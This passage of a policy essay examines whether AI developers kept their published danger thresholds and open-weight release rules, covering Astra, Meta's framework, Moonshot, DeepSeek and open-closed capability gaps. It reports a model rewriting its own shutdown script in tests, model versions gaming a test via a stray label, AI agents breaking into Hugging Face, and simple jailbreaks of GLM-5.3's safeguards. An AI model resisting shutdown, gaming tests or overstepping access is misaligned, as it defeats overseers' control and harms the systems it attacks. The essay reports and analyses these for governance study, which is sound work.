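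OpenAI has published numbers for biology that people can track. Astra is at the High level. A model would reach the next level, Critical, if it could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, or complete the work without people. The system card gives four tests whose results would suggest that a model had reached Critical.

| What the model has to predict | Astra's score | Indicative Critical level |
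|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells will assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 9.40 |

These tests measure abilities related to weapons work, so exceeding the level set for one test would not prove that a model is Critical. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on the three newest tests, calls the levels for those tests preliminary and expects to change them. It had just retired two older tests, one of them partly because some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a stray label.

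That is a good reason to replace a test, but publishing the scores makes later changes easier to judge. If OpenAI raises the first level from 0.600 to 0.700 after a model scores 0.650, anyone can see the change and ask why. No such check exists for the Critical hacking threshold, which depended on the experts' overall judgement.

### Delay or checklist?

The companies' defenders can point to a lot of restraint. OpenAI held up a valuable training run, slowed its research and spent heavily on monitoring. It also kept Astra's most dangerous functions from most customers. OpenAI clearly delayed the release, but the length of the delay is unknown because it has not published the date it originally planned. Anthropic's framework also made it harder to get help with weapons from Opus 4. Without written thresholds, both companies could more easily have launched first and discussed protections later.

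A critic would describe the same events as a checklist. The company says it can't rule out a danger, turns on controls, has its own staff confirm that they are sufficient, and releases the model. On this view, reaching a threshold now means that the next set of safeguards is due, and no longer that development might stop.

A framework is meant to reduce danger, and a company that prepares well should rarely have to halt, so an uninterrupted launch is a success if the safeguards are ready when the model is. But lenient assessment of the safeguards would also lead to an uninterrupted launch. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know in advance what the safeguards had to achieve, and neither the framework nor Astra's system card specifies this.

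The checklist reading is therefore the better guide to whether a developer will stop. The frameworks did improve safeguards, which matters a great deal for hosted models. But neither Anthropic in 2025 nor OpenAI with Astra admitted that its protections were too weak to release the model. How either would behave in that situation is unknown, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise about what it would do.

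### How far the promises held

Anthropic and OpenAI had both stated a trigger in advance. Anthropic had also described the safeguards that would follow, while OpenAI had put off setting its Critical standard and then had to work out its response in a hurry.

The closed developers recognised the thresholds well. Each acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof, and OpenAI confirmed the higher rating even though it could have used some of the outside evidence as a reason to hesitate. They did better than the flu researchers, whose work caused alarm only after they had finished it.

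Whether Anthropic and OpenAI followed their own rules depends on which provision is applied. Both added safeguards before release, although Anthropic had just narrowed one requirement. OpenAI stopped some work and continued the rest, which satisfies a rule requiring safeguards more clearly than one requiring a halt to development.

The safeguards were in place by Astra's public launch but came after the summer's incidents, which involved a model with a lower rating. They also depend on OpenAI hosting the model. If OpenAI had published the weights on 3 September, others could have removed the restrictions on Astra's hacking functions.

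## Has any open-weight developer held back a model because of its own threshold?

OpenAI could restrict Astra's hacking functions and still sell the rest because it had kept the weights. A developer that usually publishes its weights can do the same with a model that turns out to be too dangerous, by offering it only as a hosted service. Outsiders would then see a model they could use but not download, and a statement that it had crossed a danger threshold the company had announced earlier.

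There is no clear public case of an open-weight developer holding back a model because of its own threshold. Meta and Alibaba have kept leading models closed, but companies also keep models closed to make money. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made a model worse at hacking and then published it. Its rival DeepSeek has a detailed rule for withholding weights, but announced it only in December 2026.

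### What Meta promised in 2025

Meta was still publishing the weights of its Llama models when it released its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. In version 1.1, Meta (2025) described catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. One scenario was an automated break-in at a large company whose computers were fully patched and had the best available protection.

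Meta defined three levels of risk. At the Critical level, labeled "Stop development", a model would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out a scenario, and Meta could not reduce that risk for the planned release. At the High level, labeled "Do not release", a model would help significantly, but not enough to carry out a scenario. At the Moderate level, labeled "Release", a model would give no significant help.

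This was much firmer than Zuckerberg's promise ten months earlier to hold back a model after some "qualitative change". But Meta's plan for what would follow the stop was more flexible. During the pause, staff would try to reduce the risk and look for other obstacles an attacker would still face. If they found one, Meta would add new scenarios to the framework and assess the model again, which could move it to a lower level. Otherwise development would stay paused until Meta had adequate mitigations.

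This is sensible, because a model that can design a dangerous virus won't cause a pandemic if the attacker has no way to grow it. But the procedure also let Meta rewrite its test after a model had failed it, which is when outsiders should trust a change least. Meta conceded in a footnote that evaluators could not yet definitively quantify how much a model helps an attacker, so senior managers would approve the final assessment.

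### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

The 2026 version has a new name, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and different wording in almost every clause that matters here.

| Clause | February 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label for Critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| What makes a model Critical | It would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
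| Label for High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| What makes a model High | It gives significant help with a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Point of comparison | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over AI |
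| Who approves release | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |

Although Meta dropped the word "stop", its policy still effectively requires a halt when a model is rated Critical. In the explanation below its new table of thresholds, Meta wrote that it would continue developing such a model only after it had completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that brought the risk down to moderate or lower. Meta also wrote that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a development team needs broad access to the model.

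The table is looser. It allows development to proceed when catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", without defining acceptable. If a model reached Critical, someone could cite the table to justify continuing or the explanation to justify stopping. OpenAI's framework had a similar ambiguity when Astra arrived.

At the High level, both versions let Meta release a model after reducing the risk to moderate. But the 2025 label made withholding the default, while the 2026 label makes release with safeguards sound like the expected outcome. This is a bigger problem for open weights than for a hosted service, because downloaders can remove many safeguards. Meta requires mitigations that suit the way it deploys the model, so a filter on its own servers shouldn't justify publishing the weights. Meta implies that it would withhold the weights if no mitigation worked, but doesn't say so explicitly.

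### Where the new version is stricter

"Uniquely enable" is a very demanding test. If two companies' models are both available and each could guide a novice through making the same chemical weapon, neither uniquely enables the attack, because the novice could use the other one. Meta made most of its thresholds much easier to reach by changing the wording to "substantially contribute", which could describe both models.

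The new baseline may matter even more. In both versions, an outcome counts only if people can't already bring it about with existing tools. In the 2025 version, those tools could include other companies' AI models, so each new open model could make the next one look less dangerous. The 2026 version compares the model with a world that has no general-purpose AI, so a rival's release can't be used to justify Meta's. This removes the main weakness of judging a release by its marginal risk.

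Meta also widened some of the scenarios. The 2025 break-in scenario required success against state-of-the-art security, but the 2026 version covers victims whose security is typical for their kind of organisation, so a considerably weaker model could meet the threshold. Meta now also assesses its models before adding safeguards, and promises to publish a preparedness report with each frontier release, giving its evidence and its reasons for the decision.

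The decision process is less reassuring. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the two of them both set a model's risk level and decide whether to release it. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but the reports go to the same two people and an internal governance team. The board oversees compliance only in a general way. In his August 2026 letter, Zuckerberg promised to give independent directors power over the safety criteria for release, which would be a real improvement.

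Meta replaced a firm-sounding response to a very high threshold with a softer-sounding response to lower ones. I think the new policy is probably better at preventing harm, since the old trigger was so narrow that Meta might never have had to stop. But it is a worse promise, because employees and journalists could have quoted the old policy's "Stop development" back at the company.

### Closed for safety or for money?

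In August 2026, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would resume releasing some open models, acknowledging that it had stopped. The question is whether Meta stopped because a model reached a threshold.

His July 2025 remark that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced suggests a safety motive, but it was a general warning about future choices, and he did not say that any particular model had failed a test. His August 2026 letter is evidence against that motive. In it, he called labs keeping powerful models for themselves the most dangerous scenario, which makes it hard for Meta to present its own closed models as the safe choice.

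A company might keep a model closed for commercial reasons. It may not want to give rivals a free copy of a model it spent billions on, and hosted access lets it charge for use. A note beside the Moderate level in Meta's framework allows the company to consider factors outside the framework when making final deployment decisions, so Meta could find a model safe enough to publish and still keep it closed.

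These statements do not show that any particular model was kept closed for safety reasons. The preparedness reports could provide better evidence. Meta has promised to update a model's report if it opens a closed model, so the clearest sign that Meta had withheld weights because of its threshold would be a report in which it rated the model acceptable on its own servers but High if released for download.

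Alibaba's case is similar. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the company had launched its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Within weeks Alibaba released the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to a headline that accompanied TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A cautious developer would release only the weaker model, but so would one that wanted to attract programmers with a free model and charge them for a better one. Unless Alibaba connects the decision to a safety test, Qwen4-Max should not count as a case of stopping at a threshold.

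### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot gave a safety reason for changing a model before publishing it. It had launched the previous model, Kimi K3, as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish it by 27 July. In the meantime, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

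On 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's engine for running web programs, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best comparison models succeeded on 20 on average. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Moonshot then released the weights. The case for release depended on K3 being fairly weak, since its refusals offered little protection.

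The next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much stronger. Moonshot announced it in late October and disclosed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws had grown steadily with further training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced this improvement to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Before the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

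Moonshot then measured the difference with an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The scores below are Moonshot's own, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

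| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

Moonshot published the weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed.

### Removing a skill instead of withholding the model

Removing training data has a big advantage over refusal training, because a downloader can't simply switch on a skill the model never learned. If the method worked well enough, a developer could publish a useful model without its most dangerous ability, and would have much less reason to break a promise to stop.

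In this case the removal achieved little. Without it, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The removal cut that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, and the published model still solves more than twice as many of the tasks as K3 did. Maier makes the same criticism and notes that 81 per cent is a high score for a model that anyone can download. He also credits Moonshot for publishing the comparison, since developers rarely show what a model could do with and without a safety measure.

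Part of the problem is that hacking is close to ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program and work out why it crashes has learned most of what it needs to attack it. Biological weapons may be a better target for data removal, because a chatbot can be very useful without knowing much virology. The missing security material is also easy to find. An attacker with enough computing power could train K3.1 Pro on published exploits, and Moonshot's own version that scored 90.5 per cent shows roughly how much the extra training can add. It is unclear how much it would cost an outsider to recover those points.

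By Moonshot's figures, its unfiltered model would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but the filtered version was worse. An attacker who could already download V4.1-Flash therefore gained less from the filtered version than they would have from the unfiltered one.

Moonshot's rule was broader, however. Its aim, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, and Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind some that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, especially those responsible for old software that nobody checks any more, and that capabilities should spread gradually.

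The argument about defenders is good, but the comparison with closed models has a serious weakness, because the public versions of those models have safeguards that the developer controls. The public version of Astra, for example, failed almost all the exploit demonstrations that the defenders' version completed. A downloadable model slightly worse than the unrestricted Astra could still be far more useful to a criminal than the public version.

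Moonshot's aim is also a promise to stay behind the frontier, with no point at which the company would stop. If closed models reached a dangerous level of ability in January, an open model could reach it in April without extending the frontier. The three-month delay would be valuable if everyone used it to patch their software, but the rule would give no protection after that.

Moonshot's stated reason for caution was the risk of misuse, but it may have had others. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that look for software flaws. Publishing weights makes them available abroad, so Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, had good reason to show that it had reduced its model's hacking ability. If the proposal influenced Moonshot, that would be evidence that a prospective law can affect an open release.

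### DeepSeek's rule

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts of it. DeepSeek reaffirmed that it would keep publishing weights, but set conditions under which it would not. The process for a new model has six main steps.

1. DeepSeek treats published weights and hosted access as separate releases. Approval to put a model on its website doesn't carry over to the weights.
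2. It tests the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The tests examine what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and how well the available safeguards work.
3. If it wants to publish the weights, it repeats the tests without the filters that run on its servers, since downloaders won't have them.
4. In each area it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with a group of leading models, and assigns a tier. L1 is below the best open model. L2 is level with it or better, but below the leading models. L3 is level with the leading models or better.
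5. An L1 model can go out under the standard procedure. At L2, DeepSeek must analyse how close the model comes to its red lines, apply mitigations, preferably ones that survive release, and consider releasing in stages. Its ethics committee must also give explicit approval.
6. At L3, the company may not publish the weights unless the analysis shows a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and staff have documented that margin.

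If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead. It may then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reported.

The separate approval and the tests without filters are the best parts of the policy, because they address what changes when somebody downloads a model. Removing the filters can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI had published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model about a week earlier. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of tests with filters on, as in the hosted version, and in 40 per cent with them off.

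Grading each area separately is also sensible, because a model can be mediocre overall and still be the best in the world at manipulation, which an average score would not show.

The decision at L3 is harder to trust. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and hasn't committed to publishing its full analyses of the safety margin. DeepSeek will publish a statement with each model that summarises the tests and explains the decision, but outsiders may not learn the size of the margin or the minimum required.

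The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that it may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also keeps the people who test models organisationally separate from those who manage releases, which should help, but several committee members will work on the product they are judging. 刘 doubts whether companies will strictly enforce their own safety promises when these conflict with their commercial interests.

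### How an L3 model becomes an L1 model

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released, so a model's tier can fall even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a new model scores 80 on a scale of hacking ability, and experts would set the danger threshold at 75. Other companies' releases could still move that model to a lower tier.

| Date | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | Tier |
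|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 80 | 70 | 78 | L3 |
| June 2027 | 80 | 76 | 90 | L2 |
| December 2027 | 80 | 84 | 95 | L1 |

In December 2026 the model beats the best closed model, so it is L3. DeepSeek would need a documented safety margin to publish the weights. The model is 5 points over the red line, so it has no such margin and DeepSeek keeps the weights private.

By June a closed developer has launched a model that scores 90. DeepSeek's model is now L2, although nobody can download the new closed model and it may come with strict safeguards. DeepSeek still has to do the red-line analysis and get the committee's approval, but the specific rule requiring a margin no longer applies. By December 2027 another company has published an open model that scores 84. DeepSeek's model is now L1, and the standard procedure doesn't require a red-line analysis.

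The model is as dangerous to an unprepared hospital as it was a year earlier. DeepSeek would still have reason to hold it back, because L1 models must pass the ordinary safety assessment and the company has promised not to release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also records each release's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, which could alert staff to a long series of small increases. But these safeguards depend on someone deciding to consider more than the model's tier.

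DeepSeek's supporters could reply that the policy works in this example. By December 2027 anyone can download a better hacking model, so withholding this one would protect hardly anybody, and the hospital has had a year to improve its security. That is a fair argument for moving from L2 to L1, if hospitals really use the time, but it does little to justify moving from L3 to L2. A closed launch makes nothing available to download, so it shouldn't make an open release easier to approve.

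The rule also applies least to a company whose models stay a few points below the closed leaders, because such a company will never have an L3 model, however dangerous the leading models become. Meta's 2026 comparison with a world without general-purpose AI avoids this problem, because neither kind of launch changes the baseline. DeepSeek could get much of the same benefit by requiring a red-line analysis at every tier.

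### The known cases

Developers have kept weights private several times, citing safety. The table lists the clearest examples, including two from Meta in 2023 that predate its framework.

| Weights held back | Stated reason | Threshold announced beforehand? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation and spam | No | OpenAI published them all within nine months |
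| Voicebox, a speech generator, 2023 | Possible misuse | No | Meta kept the model private |
| The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, 2023 | Too little time for red-teaming | No | Meta published a coding model built on it about a month later |
| gpt-oss, July 2025 | More safety tests | Yes, OpenAI's High level | OpenAI judged the model to be below High and published it in August |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal, 2026 | Not extending the frontier of hacking ability | Only a general aim, which Moonshot gave at the launch | Moonshot published the weakened version |

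Hugging Face, AI21 Labs, the developers of Grover and the student Connor Leahy also held back models around the time of GPT-2, but none did so because of a test result they had specified in advance. GPT-3 is a doubtful case because OpenAI had a product to sell as well as safety concerns.

The unfiltered Kimi model comes closest to a model withheld under its developer's own rule. But Moonshot may have trained it only to measure the effect of removing the data, in which case Moonshot gave up very little by not publishing it. Voicebox is the best example of a developer giving something up, since Meta had an impressive result and normally shared its research, but Meta had not set a threshold for it.

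There is therefore good evidence that open-weight developers sometimes show restraint, but almost none about whether they obey thresholds. Only gpt-oss was tested against a threshold that its developer had already written down, and it passed. The public record contains no clear case of a model failing such a test, so nobody can work out how often companies keep their promises to hold back models that fail.

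The record could also be incomplete. The largest uncertainty is why Meta and Alibaba closed their leading models, and a company could abandon a dangerous model without telling anyone. A major case would probably have become public, because companies have a reason to publicise their restraint, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. But a developer might keep quiet if an announcement would show thieves which model to steal.

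## Does stopping help if others keep publishing?

A developer that withholds its weights controls only its own model. If a rival publishes an equally dangerous model a few months later, attackers get the capability anyway, and the developer has given up users and goodwill for a short delay. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do during it.

The best evidence comes from hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks without human help. Anthropic offered it only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

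In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai thought the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks. In that time it would strengthen its controls and give selected security partners access. Z.ai then published the weights. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, a competitor, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Anthropic's restraint had given defenders a head start of a little under five months.

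### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model released 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so each estimate depends partly on when it was made.

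The gap in hacking ability looks longer. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of a closed model about four months older (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

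Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average gaps in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, compared the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
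| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |

A single benchmark can badly misstate the gap between open and closed models. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5, a closed model about two months old, on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. Yet Epoch's broader index put GLM-5.3 more than half a year behind. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune their models to public tests or train on leaked questions.

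### A closed model as a warning

When a closed model passes a test of dangerous ability, everyone else can estimate when a downloadable model will pass it. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, and the results prompted international warnings. GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, followed within five months.

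The same reasoning applies to Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September after rating it Critical for hacking. If the gap stays at six to seven months, somebody will be able to publish a model with similar abilities in March or early April 2027. Companies that publish weights can therefore decide now what they would do with such a model, and they won't be able to claim that it surprised them.

This kind of forecast is rough. The gap can shrink, and AISI's earlier internal tests put it at six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare. The forecast also starts from the date a closed model became public, although its developer may have reached that level earlier. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August gave people 27 extra days of warning about Astra. The method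 fails entirely if closed developers keep their test results secret, or if an open-weight developer reaches a dangerous ability first.

### The case for publishing anyway

If only one developer stops publishing, very little may change. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, matched a closed model from 177 days earlier. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro private, people could still have downloaded Ergo or something better, so by Raschka's measure Moonshot would have delayed them by at most 84 days. A developer that withheld a model no better than Ergo would not have delayed them at all.

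If a developer stops publishing, defenders may lose a tool they need. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai makes a similar argument for GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source programmers should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed developers.

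Stopping could also concentrate power. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies rent essential AI from a handful of companies and can't inspect or adapt it. It argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only on good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. The warning about dependence is persuasive, but the argument also relied on the judgement that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. A year later, that was already hard to defend for hacking.

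A more unusual argument accepts that the harm would be large. The 2025 post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open models able to significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly because of a small chance of a terrible pandemic. Its author still thinks the benefits probably outweigh this, because outside researchers could study such models freely and the public would take AI more seriously, which would reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control. The author puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, so even a small reduction in that risk would save many lives.

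Both sides of that comparison are very uncertain. The post mentions an increase of somewhat more than 0.1 per cent in the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid, which killed about 30 million people. An increase of exactly 0.1 per cent would account for only 30,000 deaths a year. On the other side, one commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used the largest open models, since smaller ones were enough for most experiments. The author thinks the balance probably reverses once models can speed up AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help. He or she wouldn't campaign for new promises at the lower threshold, but still urges people to hold companies to the ones they have made.

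### What a few months can buy

A delay is useful when defenders can use it to make lasting fixes. If a software company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, a model that later finds the same flaw doesn't help attackers. Project Glasswing used its months of delay this way, although its figure of 10,000 vulnerabilities counts those discovered, not those repaired.

A published security fix can help attackers before it reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and built web pages that could steal files from anyone who visited them. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions tested, for about $1,000 each, after the researchers had spent over $100,000 on setup and experiments.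 Similar attacks on Chrome failed. Defenders therefore need time to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix onto people's computers, and a hospital may take far longer over the last step than Firefox does.

This difference in speed also weakens the argument from the Hugging Face attack. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that a system able to stop one attack can help stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A closed developer could also solve Hugging Face's problem without publishing its model, by giving identified emergency teams fewer restrictions or letting them keep a vetted model on their own machines.

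Another release can matter even when a similar model is already available, because it may be cheaper or easier to run. Moonshot recommended at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, which rules out most amateurs. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 but $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal group choosing its tools may care more about that difference than about a few benchmark points. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers worried about GLM-5.2 partly because advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper.

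Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought their cyber risks were exaggerated. In early autumn 2026 he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April, since little seemed to have changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A wave of serious vulnerabilities followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous, and thought that "fine" might understate the expensive changes ahead for the software industry.

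A problem with his original comparison is that GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months using Mythos to look for flaws. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence that an open Mythos would have been harmless in April. It could equally mean that the delay worked, and there is no way to observe what would have happened in 2026 without Glasswing. A few months' delay seems well worth it for hacking, where people can repair software, but worth less for a biological threat that nobody could prepare for in that time.

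### Ten developers and one mistake

Rivals may publish a dangerous model by mistake as well as on purpose, and the more developers there are, the more likely a mistake becomes. Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent.

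The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in a 2016 paper and called it the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Although everyone in the group means well, the outcome depends on the most optimistic member, who is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

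On these numbers, one developer's caution does little to prevent a release. If one of the ten never makes a mistake, the chance of a release falls only from 65 to 61 per cent. If all ten cut their error rate to 2 per cent, it falls to about 18 per cent. Better tests that every developer can use would therefore reduce the risk much more than perfect judgement at one company.

The 65 per cent figure assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but real developers share benchmarks, research papers and sometimes staff. If all ten relied on the same test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one publishes would be 10 per cent. In an intermediate case, if there is a 5 per cent chance that a shared test misleads everyone, and independent mistakes account for the rest of each developer's 10 per cent chance of a mistake, the chance that at least one publishes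 is about 45 per cent.

Shared mistakes are rarer overall but worse when they happen, because no cautious developer is left to object. Developers' decisions can also affect one another even when their tests are independent. For example, once one company has published, the next can truthfully say that its model adds little risk.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by acting only if most of the group agrees. If ten judges each err independently 10 per cent of the time, the chance that a majority wrongly favours release is about 1 in 7,000. The same rule could block a release that one developer correctly judges to be safe, but that developer could ask again with better evidence.

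### Who does withholding delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models many of these arguments mathematically, adding up the benefits and harms to society under different release policies. It distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign intelligence agencies, can steal a withheld model, copy its behaviour or find a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly can't, so they gain the most from an open release. Defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, can eventually find a substitute too, but may take longer than an intelligence agency.

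In the model, each group obtains a good enough substitute at a constant rate λ. The chance that a group has one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and the average wait is 1/λ years. In the basic example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding gives those adversaries more time with the capability than it gives defenders. Immediate publication benefits only people who would otherwise still be waiting. After one year, it adds 39 per cent (e^(−0.95)) of the full benefit for these adversaries and 50 per cent (e^(−0.70)) for defenders. An opportunistic attacker with no other source gets the full benefit.

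That last figure is why the result doesn't settle the argument in favour of publishing. Society may care more about thousands of new amateur attackers than about whether hospitals or spies had to wait longer. The paper compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of cases in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish at once, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give defenders access first, then publish | 31.3% |
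| Keep the model hosted | 18.3% |
| Publish at once, with almost no restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on which assumptions the modeller tried, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range of assumptions, keeping the model hosted was best in 32.3 per cent of cases, nearly the same share as publishing immediately with safeguards. In the main set of cases, hosting was best in 2.5 per cent of those where opportunistic misuse was mildest and 38.2 per cent of those where it was most severe.

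The model can also help judge how long a head start defenders should get. Protection works only if defenders finish deploying it before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In the basic example, defenders need about five months on average. Their chance of finishing in time is 9 per cent if the developer waits two weeks before publishing, as Z.ai did, and 55 per cent if it waits five months. If the developer never publishes, the chance is still only 72 per cent, because adversaries may find a substitute first.

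None of these numbers comes from data, and nobody has measured how quickly spies or hospitals obtain substitutes. The model also assumes that the two groups obtain them independently, but when a rival publishes its weights, both can download them on the same day. If rivals' releases are the main source of substitutes, the two rates should be closer together than in the basic example, and withholding would put defenders at less of a disadvantage.

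Finally, the model assumes that the developer will carry out the policy it announces, even if a different one would pay better.

### Promises that depend on rivals

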